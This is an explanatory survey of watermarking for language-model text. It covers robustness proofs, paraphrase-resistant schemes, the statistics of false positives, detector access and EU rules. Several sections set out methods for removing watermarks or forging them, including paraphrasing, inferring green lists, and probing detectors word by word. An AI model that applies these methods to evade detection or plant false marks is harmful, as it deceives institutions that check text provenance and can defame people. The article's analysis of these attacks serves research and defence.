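The proof does not depend on how the watermark works, so it covers marks in a text's meaning as well as in its words. The rewriter can be a weaker writer than the marked model, as long as it can recognise when a change has made the answer worse. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues also carried out the attack on three published schemes, including those of Kirchenbauer and colleagues and Kuditipudi and colleagues, and removed the watermarks with only a minor loss of quality.

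The proof relies on three assumptions, and each can fail:

- The rewriter can judge quality. A student who cannot follow a technical report will not notice when a change introduces an error.
- Small changes often preserve quality. In a computer program or a mathematical proof, most random changes break something.
- Small changes connect all the good answers. In a rhyming poem, replacing the word at the end of a line spoils the rhyme until another line changes too. If the rewriter rejects every version that is temporarily worse, the walk stays near the original, and a watermark tied to the poem's overall structure might survive.

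Even when all three hold, the walk may need so many steps that nobody would bother. Aaronson concludes from the result that, under plausible assumptions, no watermark for language models will be completely foolproof. He still hopes that watermarks in the underlying concepts will be much harder to remove, although they have no theoretical guarantees.

The watermarks in Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT mark individual word choices. An ordinary paraphrase changes most of those choices, so the general proof hardly matters for these watermarks.

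### Whether a removable watermark is worth having

Nobody in the debate over whether these watermarks are useful disputes that people can remove them. The blogger Sean Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, points out that the code of practice for the EU AI Act calls for marks that are difficult to separate from the content. He argues that no text watermark can meet this standard, because even a fairly weak model without a watermark can reword the text. Under the Act, marking methods should also be interoperable where technically feasible, and Goedecke thinks publishing the methods would destroy the secrecy they depend on.

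The last point is weaker than the others, because the detectors depend on a secret key rather than a secret method. Public access to a detector is a more serious problem. Li, the first author of the textGrain report, told 樊 that with unlimited access, someone could keep revising a text and checking it until the watermark was gone. OpenAI, unlike Mistral, therefore gives its detector only to approved researchers and organisations.

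Someone who wants to avoid detection may not need to remove a watermark. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) argued that a determined cheat could use a model without one, so a company that added a watermark would lose customers and catch nobody. He quoted an OpenAI survey in which nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. The argument about losing customers is much weaker now that the large rivals use watermarks too. The argument about cheats still holds, because anyone can run an open model without a watermark.

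The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whose defence of watermarks Aaronson recommends, replies that most people will not bother to remove them. His evidence is the style detector Pangram. Anyone can use it to check a text and revise until it passes, but he says almost nobody does and people "just… get caught". He counts it as a success for the watermark if a student rewrites the whole text in their own words, and he argues that a student who uses a removal tool has shown that they knew they were cheating.

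The Pangram evidence is suggestive, but it leaves out people who revise their texts until they pass, because they don't get caught. Nobody in this dispute estimates how many people use a model's text unchanged and how many reword it first, although the value of a removable watermark depends mostly on that ratio.

Li's own view falls between the two sides. He expects textGrain to work mainly against people who copy and paste a model's output unchanged, and to be of little use against careful rewriting.

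Goedecke accepts that watermarks may flag careless users but doubts that this adds much. In a later post, *AI text watermarking is not a big deal*, Goedecke argues that attentive readers and tools such as Pangram already recognise unedited model text, so a watermark won't catch anyone who now gets away with passing it off as their own.

Asking a model to avoid its usual style may fool a reader or a style detector, but the text still carries the watermark if nobody edits it. The developer of a watermark test can also calculate its false positive rate, which matters to a university that has to justify an accusation. A style detector may work better on text that someone has paraphrased with another model. Mowshowitz expects the detector Pangram to flag such text even when the watermark is gone, since a model still wrote the final wording.

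He worries most that people will use a negative result as a defence. If a university trusts the watermark test, a student who has removed the mark can cite the clean result as evidence of innocence, and may be harder to challenge than if the test did not exist.

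## Schemes built to survive paraphrase

A paraphrase replaces marked words and changes the seeding windows around them. A scheme can avoid the damage from changed windows by basing its pattern on something that rewording doesn't change. A few schemes are also designed to keep their signal when the marked words change.

### One green list for every position

In *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023) removed the seeding window. Their scheme, Unigram, uses the key once to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then uses that split for every token of every text. Otherwise the program writes and tests text as before. If an editor changes "grey" to "overcast", every other token stays on the same list.

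Zhao and colleagues prove that Unigram tolerates twice as many edits as a green list with a one-token window. The proof counts how much evidence one edit can spoil. With a one-token window, each piece of evidence is a pair of neighbouring tokens. Replacing "grey" in "cold and grey today" breaks the pairs "and grey" and "grey today". With a fixed list, each piece of evidence is a single token, so the same edit spoils only one. For a window of h tokens, an edit can spoil up to h + 1 pieces, and replacing η of T tokens can lower z by at most

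(h + 1) · η / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The paper's inequality omits the factor 1/√(γ(1 − γ)), which is part of the paper's definition of z. At γ = 0.5, the inequality therefore understates the largest possible fall in z by half. The comparison between windows still holds, because it depends only on the number of spoiled tokens.

Suppose a 200-token text has 160 green tokens, γ is 0.5 and the detector flags a text when z exceeds 4. An attacker has to bring the count down to 128. This is the smallest number of replacements that could do it, if every one does as much damage as possible:

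| Seeding window | Replacements needed |
|---|---|
| None (Unigram) | 32 |
| 1 token | 16 |
| 2 tokens | 11 |
| 4 tokens | 7 |

The fixed list also survived paraphrase better in experiments. Zhao and colleagues watermarked LLaMA-7B's continuations of Wikipedia passages and had ChatGPT rewrite them. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector found 87% of the Unigram texts and 57% of those marked using a one-token window. When DIPPER rewrote the texts at the stronger of two settings, the rates were 78% and 49%. For answers to Reddit questions rewritten by ChatGPT, they were 44% and 33%.

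A fixed list makes false positives harder to control, because a common word has the same colour wherever it appears. If "the" occurs ten times in a 200-token human text and happens to be green, it adds five more green tokens than expected, or 0.7 standard deviations. The same happens in nearly every English text until the company changes the key. Zhao and colleagues therefore offer a second detector that counts each distinct token once. Its false positive rate matched the theory on 6,200 unmarked texts, but it detected fewer watermarked texts after paraphrasing. When ChatGPT rewrote LLaMA-13B's Wikipedia continuations, the second detector caught 68% of them, compared with 78% for the first.

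The larger drawback is that the green list is harder to keep secret. Anyone who collects enough marked text can look for words that are more frequent than in human writing. Zhao and colleagues tried this with 2,500 answers, about 700,000 tokens, and then replaced the words they believed to be green with dictionary synonyms. The detector's AUC fell from 1.00 to between 0.93 and 0.94, and they conclude that evasion is difficult. But under the same bell-curve assumption, a detector in that range catches only 40% to 45% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 1%. The crude synonyms damaged the writing, raising its perplexity from 45 to about 189, but a language model told which words to avoid would probably damage it less.

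An attacker who can query the detector has an even easier method. Submitting "apple" hundreds of times in a row shows whether "apple" is green, as Chang, Krishna and colleagues (2024) point out in *PostMark*. Zhao and colleagues suggest changing the list from time to time, which limits how long a stolen list is useful.

### Green lists that follow the meaning

*A Semantic Invariant Robust Watermark for Large Language Models* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme whose green lists are meant to change with the context but stay the same when someone rewords it. Before each token, an embedding model turns all the preceding text into numbers that represent its meaning. A small neural network converts those numbers into a value close to +1 or −1 for every token in the vocabulary. The program multiplies these values by δ and adds them to the language model's scores, so the tokens with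 values close to +1 act as a green list.

Liu and colleagues train the network to give similar lists to passages with similar meanings, and to favour each token in about half of all contexts. The detector recomputes the lists and averages the values of the tokens that appear. The average should be near zero in unmarked text.

They compared their scheme, SIR, with ordinary green lists on 200-token texts from LLaMA-7B. These are the detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%:

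| Change to the text | Fixed list | One-token window | Three-token window | SIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 59% | 54% | 23% | 74% |
| DIPPER, new words | 72% | 45% | 22% | 77% |
| DIPPER, new words and order | 77% | 47% | 15% | 88% |
| Emoji inserted, then deleted | 97% | 1% | 0.4% | 97% |

Liu and colleagues call the three green-list versions KGW-1, KGW-2 and KGW-4. They count the windows differently in one sentence, but they treat KGW-1 as a fixed list in their analysis, and the emoji results fit that reading. In the emoji attack, a user asks the model to put an emoji after every word and then deletes the emojis, which leaves the words in place but changes every seeding window.

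In the table, lengthening the window from one token to three cut detection by more than half after every kind of paraphrase. SIR's advantage over the fixed list is harder to explain. A replaced token loses its mark under either scheme, so SIR should do about as well as the fixed list, which Liu and colleagues themselves describe as the upper bound for methods of this type. The two schemes may differ in strength, and some of the gap may be noise, since both did better under the heavier DIPPER setting than under the lighter one.

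SIR does hide its lists better. Liu and colleagues tried to infer the favoured words from the frequencies of 181 common words and found this about as hard as for a watermark with a three-token window. It was somewhat easier when all the texts were about one subject.

In exchange, the developer can no longer calculate the false positive rate. A hash function makes the lists independent of what people write, but a trained network only approximates that independence. Liu and colleagues say they cannot guarantee it for kinds of text outside the training data. The embedding model also increased the time to write 200 tokens with LLaMA-7B from 5.76 seconds to 7.23, or to 5.81 when the two models ran in parallel.

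A newer scheme also uses the meaning of the candidate tokens. In *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026) compute the signal from embeddings of both the context and the token, and disguise the signal with secret random matrices. A replacement with a similar meaning should then get a similar score, even in another language. They report strong results, particularly against translation, and competitive text quality when the watermark is weak.

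### Accepting or rejecting whole sentences

*SemStamp* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies the watermark to whole sentences and leaves the choice of words to the model. An embedding model represents each sentence as a point in a space where sentences with similar meanings lie close together. Three secret random planes divide this space into eight regions. Each sentence has a three-digit signature, with one digit per plane, which is 1 or 0 depending on which side of the plane the sentence falls.

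Suppose the model has just written "Days grow shorter in autumn", with the signature 101. The next sentence takes four steps:

1. The program uses 101 to seed a random choice of two valid regions out of eight, say 010 and 110.
2. The model writes "Many people enjoy the colours". Its signature is 001, so the program rejects it.
3. The model tries "Leaves turn yellow because the green pigment breaks down". Its signature is 010, which is valid.
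4. The program checks that the sentence is not too close to any plane. The cosine between its embedding and the direction of each plane must be above 0.02 in absolute value. If so, the sentence goes into the text.

Now someone rewrites the sentence. These made-up cosines show what can happen:

| Sentence | Plane 1 | Plane 2 | Plane 3 | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves turn yellow because the green pigment breaks down. | −0.12 | 0.31 | −0.05 | 010 |
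| As chlorophyll decays, the foliage goes yellow. | −0.09 | 0.27 | −0.02 | 010 |
| Yellow foliage is a sign of decaying chlorophyll. | −0.07 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 011 |

The first paraphrase shares only "the" and "yellow" with the original, so a green list would have lost nearly all its evidence, but the sentence is still valid in SemStamp. The second paraphrase shifts the emphasis, which moves the sentence across a plane and into a blocked region. The changed signature also gives the next sentence a different seed, so SemStamp can lose the evidence from two sentences, just as a green list with a one-token window can lose the evidence from two tokens when one changes.

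The detector counts valid sentences and computes z with γ = 0.25. A text has far fewer sentences than tokens, so the detector can tolerate few invalid ones. The probability that all ten sentences of a short text are valid by chance is about 1 in a million. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector needs seven valid sentences, so two changed signatures could be enough to hide the watermark if each makes two sentences invalid.

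The random planes may also separate sentences with nearly the same meaning. *k-SemStamp* (2024) replaces the planes with clusters of similar sentences, which it learns from text in one field, such as news. This makes the signatures more stable, but the developer has to know the field in advance.

*SimMark* (Dabiriaghdam and Wang, 2025) uses the similarity between neighbouring sentences instead of regions. The program accepts a new sentence if its cosine similarity to the previous one is between 0.68 and 0.76, and otherwise has the model generate another, up to 100 times. The detector gives a sentence one point if its similarity is inside this interval and e^(−250d) points if it is outside, where d is the distance to the nearest edge. For example, a similarity of 0.762 scores 0.61 points, and 0.77 scores 0.08.

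Dabiriaghdam and Wang compared the schemes on news text from OPT-1.3B, with a false positive rate of 1%:

| Scheme | No change | Pegasus | Parrot | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, fewest shared word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, one-token window | 98% | 82% | 32% | 17% | 6% |
| SIR | 99% | 79% | 63% | 25% | 21% |
| SemStamp | 94% | 84% | 56% | 34% | 31% |
| k-SemStamp | 98% | 93% | 79% | 56% | 50% |
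| SimMark | 97% | 90% | 88% | 60% | 39% |

For the last column, GPT-3.5 wrote several versions of each sentence, and the attacker kept one that shared few word pairs with the original. Hou and colleagues designed this attack, which hurts the green list most because its one-token window depends on word pairs.

The figures for the other schemes come from earlier papers, and Dabiriaghdam and Wang could not fully reproduce those for the two SemStamp versions. The test also favors sentence-level marks, because every paraphraser worked on one sentence at a time. *SAMark* (2026) points out that schemes that depend on sentence order are highly vulnerable when a paraphraser reorders, splits or merges sentences. People routinely make these changes when they rewrite a paragraph.

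Generating sentences that are then rejected takes computing time. On book summaries, SemStamp needed an average of 20.9 candidates for every sentence it kept, k-SemStamp 13.3 and SimMark 7.1. Hou and colleagues could cut SemStamp's slowdown to a factor of about 5 by dropping the check for sentences near a plane, but more paraphrases would then cross into another region.

Another weakness of SimMark as evidence is that its false positive rate depends on how often the similarity between neighbouring sentences in human writing falls in the interval. Dabiriaghdam and Wang estimate this frequency from samples, so a writer whose neighbouring sentences usually have a similarity of about 0.7 could trigger the detector repeatedly.

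### How many meanings an answer can have

A watermark that ignores wording can't use the choice between "grey" and "overcast". It needs a choice between meanings, and there may be few. *PASA* (2026) states this limit as a theorem. Suppose the detector treats all answers with the same meaning alike, and P(k) is the probability that the model gives an answer with meaning k. If the watermark does not change these probabilities, the lowest possible miss rate is

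Σ max(P(k) − α, 0)

where α is the permitted false positive rate. The reason is simple. A person might write an answer with meaning k, so the detector may flag that meaning under at most a share α of all keys. Marked answers with that meaning can therefore add at most α to the detection rate.

At α = 1%, the miss rate is 99% when an answer has only one possible meaning, so the detector does no better than chance. The rate is 90% with ten equally likely meanings and 50% with fifty, and it can reach zero only with at least a hundred. A long essay has many more possible meanings, but a short factual answer may have only one. Grouping answers more coarsely lets the watermark survive heavier rewriting but raises the miss rate. A developer can also lower the miss rate by letting the watermark change what the model says.

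### Inserting words into a finished text

PostMark marks a text after the model has written it, so a company can apply it to another company's output. Chang and colleagues prepare a secret table that pairs each word in a vocabulary with the embedding of a random document. To mark a text, the program computes the text's embedding and finds the words whose table entries are closest to it. It then keeps those that suit the subject and asks a language model (GPT-4o in the main experiments) to rewrite the text so it includes them. By default, the number of words is 12% of the text's length, or 24 for a 200-word text.

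The detector embeds the suspect text, rebuilds the word list and checks what share of those words, or close synonyms, appear in the text. This works after a paraphrase if the text's overall meaning, and therefore its word list, has hardly changed.

Chang and colleagues compared PostMark with other schemes on continuations of Wikipedia passages. These are the detection rates after GPT-3.5 had paraphrased them sentence by sentence, at a false positive rate of 1%:

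| Scheme | Llama-3-8B, base model | Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy per token | 3.6 bits | 1.6 bits | 1.4 bits |
| Green list, one-token window | 75% | 22% | 16% |
| Unigram | 93% | 41% | 56% |
| Gumbel-max | 37% | 5% | 5% |
| PostMark | 64% | 46% | 69% |

The token watermarks lost much more of their signal on chat models, which have low entropy. PostMark depends less on entropy because the second model adds new words even where the first model had few likely options.

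On OPT-1.3B, Unigram reached 77% after paraphrase and Gumbel-max reached 81%, well above the published figures for SIR, SemStamp and k-SemStamp. But Chang and colleagues had tuned the token schemes for robustness, and they found that Unigram and Gumbel-max produced a lot of repetition. GPT-4 Turbo compared watermarked and unwatermarked text from the base Llama model and judged the Unigram version at least as good in only 17% of cases.

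PostMark has its own trade-off between robustness and quality. The table shows how it changes for text from GPT-4:

| Words inserted | Marked text judged at least as good | Detected after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 84% | 21% |
| 12% | 64% | 59% |
| 20% | 62% | 83% |
| 30% | 55% | 98% |

Some insertions change the content. In one example, the rewriting model added a sentence praising an officer's attention to detail, which the original had not mentioned. On a test of biographies, the share of claims that Wikipedia supported fell from 40.2% to 37.3% with PostMark, and about as much with Unigram and the ordinary green list. Two annotators who knew that a program had inserted words found only 3% of them.

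### Error-correcting codes

An error-correcting code lets a receiver recover a message even if some of its bits arrive wrong. In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn treat edits to the text as errors of this kind.

An ordinary code's visible structure would reveal the watermark, so Christ and Gunn construct codes whose codewords look random to anyone without the key. For each answer, the program draws a fresh codeword and uses its bits in place of the sampler's random numbers. Where several continuations are plausible, the bits of the text tend to match the codeword. The detector treats the text as a damaged codeword and uses the key to look for the hidden structure.

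The structure comes from parity checks. Roughly speaking, the key lists small groups of positions, and in a codeword the bits of each group usually add up to an even number. In random text, this happens half the time. If someone flips a share e of the bits at random, a group of four that was even stays even with probability

(1 + (1 − 2e)⁴) / 2

This is 70% when 10% of the bits are wrong and 53% when 25% are wrong. Both are above 50%, so a detector with enough groups can still find the mark.

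Christ and Gunn prove that their watermark survives cropping, random substitutions at any fixed rate below one half, and random deletions at any fixed rate below one, provided the remaining text is long enough. The watermark is also undetectable in the strict sense that Christ, Gunn and Zamir defined, if certain standard cryptographic problems are as hard as researchers believe.

An editor chooses which words to change, so random errors are a poor model of editing. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) gives a guarantee that covers substitutions, insertions and deletions chosen by an adversary, as long as the total stays below a fixed fraction of the text. Insertions and deletions are difficult for ordinary codes because they shift the position of every later symbol. In the new codes, each symbol carries an index that points to its place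 in an underlying code, so the decoder can still use it after neighbouring symbols are deleted. The proof requires a large alphabet of possible symbols.

Neither proof covers paraphrase. The two sentences about yellow leaves mean the same thing, but turning one into the other takes almost as many edits as writing a new sentence. Any guarantee based on the number of edits has this gap, including Unigram's, and Zhao and colleagues state that they make no theoretical claim about paraphrasing. A proof that covered every rewording would conflict with the impossibility result of Zhang, Edelman and colleagues wherever that result's assumptions hold.

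Predictable text also introduces errors before anyone edits it, because a forced bit matches the codeword only half the time. If only one bit in 17 is free, about 47% of the bits are random errors. A detector can compensate for this in theory, but it may need an impractical amount of text.

### Why deployed schemes still use nearby tokens

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* that existing schemes use seeding windows of one to three tokens. Google's published version of SynthID-Text uses four.

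Among the developers, Dathathri and colleagues stress text quality and speed, and Li expects textGrain to work mainly on text that nobody has changed. If the text is unchanged, there is no reason to accept the drawbacks of making a watermark resist paraphrase.

The other likely reasons are inferences. A chat service shows its answer as the model writes it, but with SemStamp it couldn't show a sentence until the program had accepted it, and the program may discard 20 others first. Seeding from tokens with a hash function also lets a company calculate its false positive rate. A fixed green list would be fast enough, but if a service had hundreds of millions of users, someone would soon collect enough text to infer the list.

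Meaning-based schemes also create a maintenance problem. Phan and colleagues note that the detector may need the exact embedding model and division into regions that the program used to mark the text. A company that replaces its embedding model would have to keep the old one for as long as it wanted to test old texts. With a hash function, it only has to store the old keys, the tokenizer and a few settings.

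Improving the detector avoids these drawbacks. Mansouri and colleagues give this as a reason for leaving the green list alone. Their detector needs no change to the service that generates the text, and it also works on text that a company marked years ago. In their tests, it raised the AUC by 10 to 15 percentage points over the usual count. But it can only use evidence that the paraphraser leaves in the text.

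## What a positive or negative result proves

A university that runs a student's essay through a watermark detector gets a p-value or a yes-or-no answer. Before accusing the student, it needs to know whether it can trust the detector's stated false positive rate, and what besides cheating could have put the watermark in the essay.

### When the stated false positive rate is wrong

Repetition can make the false positive rate much higher than the stated one. Suppose a person writes a 200-token contract, half of which is one ten-token phrase repeated ten times, always after the same words. The detector then counts each of ten chance results ten times. The green count still averages 100 when γ = 0.5, but its standard deviation rises from 7.1 to 16.6. A threshold of 117 green tokens, which should flag 1% of unmarked texts, would flag this contract under about 16% of all keys.

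Fernandez and colleagues gave two corrections in an earlier paper, *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023). One is to count each combination of seeding window and token only once. That leaves 110 combinations in the contract, and at least 68 must be green for the test to flag it at the 1% level.

A detector can also use exact tail probabilities instead of the z-test's bell curve. For 200 tokens and γ = 0.25, this raises the threshold for a false positive rate of one in a million from 80 green tokens to 82.

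*VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies both corrections to a green-list watermark. The researchers set the false positive rate at 1 in 100,000 and tested a million unmarked texts, so they could expect up to ten false alarms, and they got six. The detector still found 99.4% of marked 200-token texts.

Neither correction protects against running many tests and reporting only the positive one. If a lecturer tests 20 paragraphs of an unmarked essay separately, each at a false positive rate of 1%, the chance that at least one is flagged is 18%. If the lecturer runs each paragraph through three companies' detectors, that makes 60 tests, and the chance rises to 45%. To keep the overall chance at 1%, each test would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 6,000. But the count has to include the tests that found nothing, and an accused student may have no way of knowing how many there were.

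### From a flagged essay to a probability

Even an accurate false positive rate does not give the probability that a flagged essay is marked. Suppose a university tests 1,000 essays with a detector that catches 80% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones, about the rates that Rijo reports for OpenAI's detector on 200-token passages. The outcome depends on how many of the essays are marked:

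| Marked essays among the 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged essays that are marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 5 | 99% |
| 100 | 80 | 9 | 90% |
| 10 | 8 | 10 | 45% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule:

P(marked | flagged) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)α)

Here π is the share of essays that are marked, d is the detection rate and α is the false positive rate. All three rows use the same detector. The university usually has to guess π. In a class where almost nobody uses a marked model, more than half of the flagged students would be innocent.

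OpenAI considered the problem of false positives when it held back an earlier watermark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it*, the false positive rate was low for any one text, but checking large volumes would still have misidentified many.

A stricter threshold wrongly flags fewer essays. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detection rate is about 53%, so the detector would find about five of the ten marked essays in the last row and wrongly flag one unmarked essay.

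A detector's score is more useful than a yes or no, because two essays that are both labeled "watermarked" can differ greatly in how likely they are to be marked. If the scores of marked and unmarked essays follow two bell curves of equal width, a detection rate of 80% at 1% false positives means the two averages are 3.2 standard deviations apart. In the class with ten marked essays, an essay that only just crosses the threshold then has about a 10% chance of being marked, while one that scores five standard deviations above the average for unmarked essays has a 99.8% chance.

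### Why a negative result is weak evidence

In the class with 100 watermarked essays, the detector leaves 911 essays unflagged, and 20 of those are watermarked. A negative result therefore lowers the chance that an essay is watermarked from 10% to about 2%, which looks like good evidence of innocence.

But this assumes that nobody edited the marked essays. If a quarter of the words were changed to synonyms, the detector would find about 17 of the 100 marked essays, the same rate as in OpenAI's test. A negative result would then lower the chance that an essay is marked only from 10% to 8.5%.

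According to Anthropic, Claude's text may also have no detectable mark because the passage is too short, or because it came from a model that did not yet support marking or a platform that doesn't support it. A negative result from one company's detector also doesn't rule out that another company's model wrote the text. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company's public tool for checking images draws no definite conclusion when it finds no mark.

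### What a genuine mark leaves open

A positive result means one company's key probably influenced the choice of words. Anthropic says its watermark shows only that Claude was likely involved at some point, and that it cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

A watermark depends on who chose the words, so a university that wants to know who did the thinking needs other evidence. If a researcher writes a paper in Spanish and has Claude translate it into English, Claude chooses every English word, so the whole translation carries the watermark even though the argument and findings are the researcher's. If a student gets a thesis and an outline from Claude but then writes the essay without it, the essay has no watermark.

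When Claude proofreads a text and corrects only grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words remain the writer's, and the few corrections may contain too little text for a detector to find a watermark. For edits heavier than proofreading but lighter than translation, the result depends on how much Claude rewrote and how long the text is.

When OpenAI considered its earlier watermark, it worried that detection could unfairly affect people who write in English as a second language and use ChatGPT to improve their drafts. These detections would be true positives, since the text would contain the watermark. The unfairness would come from a rule that treats every watermark as proof of cheating.

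The mark doesn't identify a user either. Anthropic says that neither the watermark nor its key contains any information about a person, an organisation or a chat. A company that keeps logs could search them for a matching answer, but then the evidence would come from the logs. Anthropic adds that a mark doesn't establish who owns a text or who is legally responsible for it.

### Marks on text the model never wrote

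Someone who collects enough watermarked text can infer which words the key makes more likely and write new text that tests positive for the watermark, as Jovanović, Staab and Vechev showed in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024).

An easier way to mislead with a positive result is to start from genuine output and edit it. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of inserting a person's name into a defamatory sentence. Changing one name in a marked text of 400 tokens spoils the evidence from only a few tokens, so the text still tests positive. That result is correct for the text as a whole but misleading about the altered sentence. Anthropic warns more generally that people may change marked text or combine it with other material after Claude has produced it.

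The length of the seeding window strongly affects how easy a watermark is to forge. Milis and colleagues tried to forge a Meta watermark by studying a collection of marked text. They succeeded on most texts with a two-token window but on at most 3% with a three-token window.

### Checking a text without trusting the company

In an ordinary watermarking scheme, only the company that holds the key can run the test. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues describe two problems with this in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*. A patient who wants to know whether a model wrote a summary of their medical record would have to send the record to the company. And if someone sues the company over a harmful text, the court would have to ask the company whether the text came from its model. Publishing the key would solve both problems, but it would also let anyone add the watermark to any text.

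Fairoze and colleagues use a digital signature instead, which the company makes with a secret key and anyone can check with a public one. The program works as follows:

1. The model writes a short opening passage in the normal way.
2. The program hashes the passage, signs the hash with the secret key and adds error correction. It then scrambles the result so that its bits look random.
3. The model continues in short blocks of tokens, one for each bit. The program has it rewrite a block until the hash of the block equals the required bit. Since half of all blocks match by chance, this takes about two tries on average.
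4. A tester hashes the blocks to recover the bits, undoes the scrambling and checks the signature against the opening passage.

Sometimes only one next word fits, as with "Rex" after "Tyrannosaurus". If that word hashes to the wrong bit, the program accepts the wrong bit and relies on the error correction to repair it.

A forger without the secret key would have to copy a long enough stretch of watermarked text. But the scheme only works on long answers with little editing. If the signature had 400 bits and each bit took a block of two tokens, it would fill 800 tokens. Changing one word in the opening passage changes the passage's hash, so the signature no longer matches. The guarantee therefore covers only texts in which a long enough stretch is unchanged.

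VOW keeps the green list but changes how the tester uses the company's key. Before marking any text, the company publishes a signed record that fixes the public half of its key, the tokenizer, the window length, γ, the rule for repeats and the threshold. To test a text, the tester lists each distinct pair of window and token, disguises the pairs mathematically and sends them to the company. The company applies its secret key to the disguised pairs and returns the results with a proof that the key it used matches the public half in the record. The tester removes the disguise, sees which tokens are green and runs the binomial test.

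The company learns only how many combinations the text contains. It can refuse to answer, but a false answer would fail the check. The tester can give the text and the exchange to a court, which can confirm the result without asking the company again. This deals with both of Fairoze and colleagues' problems.

The detector reveals the colour of each token to the tester, so a forger can submit candidate words, keep the green ones and build up a text that passes. Luan and colleagues succeeded with this method against all three green-list detectors they tried. They conclude that a positive result is evidence of the text's origin only if nobody used the detector's answers to write the text. Because the queries are disguised, the company also can't see what people ask about, so it would have to spot a forger by the number of queries.

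### Publishing half of a watermark

Companies keep their detectors private largely because they expect attackers to use them. Milis and colleagues measured how much a detector actually helps. They marked answers from a small Qwen model with TextSeal's two-key scheme and set the false positive rate at 0.1%. To test removal they attacked marked answers averaging 360 tokens, and to test forgery they altered answers that people had written. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded when the detector used both keys:

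| Attack | No detector | Detector answers yes or no | Detector shows a score for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the mark by paraphrasing | 82% | 93% | 99.5% |
| Remove the mark by changing up to 10% of the words | 7% | 8% | 98% |
| Forge the mark by paraphrasing | 0.1% | 0.3% | 6% |
| Forge the mark by changing up to 10% of the words | 0.1% | 0.1% | 48% |

A yes-or-no detector gave little help to anyone except people who were already paraphrasing, and their success rate was high without it. Token scores help an attacker more, because they show exactly which words to replace. Returning only a p-value for the whole text is nearly as risky, because an attacker can remove one word, see how the p-value changes and work out that word's score. The company therefore has a reason to withhold the p-value, but the university needs it to tell a borderline essay from a clear case.

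Milis and colleagues propose the arrangement that TextSeal2 also allows, with one key public and the other secret. A forger can then raise the public score, but on human text the private score stays where chance left it. The company, which has both keys, looks for the imbalance:

T = S_pub − S_priv

If nobody has tampered with the text, each token's difference between the two scores is as likely to be positive as negative. The company randomly flips the signs of these differences many times and counts how often the total is at least as extreme as T. If this happens very rarely, the company reports tampering.

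The tampering test caught most forgers who pushed the public score as high as they could. Forgers did better when they stopped at a public p-value 100 times below the threshold, and 45% of the human answers they altered this way passed both the watermark test and the tampering test.

A rough calculation suggests why the figure is close to one half. Let x be the public score and y the private one, both in standard deviations above chance. The watermark test and the tampering test then depend on

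(x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2

Both values have a threshold of about 3.1. If a forger raises x to 4.4, both are right at the threshold when y is 0. On a human text y is random, so it is positive half the time, and then the forgery passes as watermarked without looking tampered with. By this reasoning, no other x gives the forger a better chance than one half. If the company accepted 1% false alarms in the tampering test, the forger's best chance would fall to about 30%, but more honest texts would be reported as forged.

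Milis and colleagues call the company's risk "real but bounded". That is fair for removal, since simple paraphrasing already works without a detector. But it understates the risk of forgery, because attackers who can see token scores succeed 45% of the time, and a forged text could defame someone. A company reveals much less if it answers only yes or no on the public half. However, it then could not give other platforms the public key for their own detectors, because anyone with the key can compute the token scores.

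### The EU Code and access to detectors

Article 50 of the EU AI Act sets the marking duty, which has applied from launch to systems released since August 2, 2026. A code of practice, published on June 10, 2026, describes how to comply. Signing is voluntary, and the code adds no duties beyond those in the Act, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026) reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to show compliance. Anthropic says there are around 190 signatories.

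Under the final Code's main rule for text, signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens and may leave shorter text unmarked, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). OpenAI's detector misses about one in five 200-token psychology passages, so the requirement starts at a length where detection is still unreliable.

Signatories must also offer a way to detect their marks, in principle free of charge. Services with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users a reasonable fee if detection is expensive to run. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society organisations must always have free access without volume limits.

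The public has much less access to text detectors than to image detectors. As of early December 2026, Anthropic's text detector is in private preview, and organisations have to apply to use it. Those eligible include the groups above, educational organisations and some businesses that need to check their own Claude output. Anthropic describes this restriction as consistent with the Code and plans to widen access. OpenAI lets anyone check images and audio, but when it announced its text watermark in October, it limited text detection to approved researchers and organisations. It says that views on responsible uses of text detection are still developing. Mistral's page is open to everyone.

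A university may therefore be able to test an essay for Claude's watermark while the student who wrote it cannot. *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) quotes Scott Aaronson as "gratified" that the law passed but "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools.

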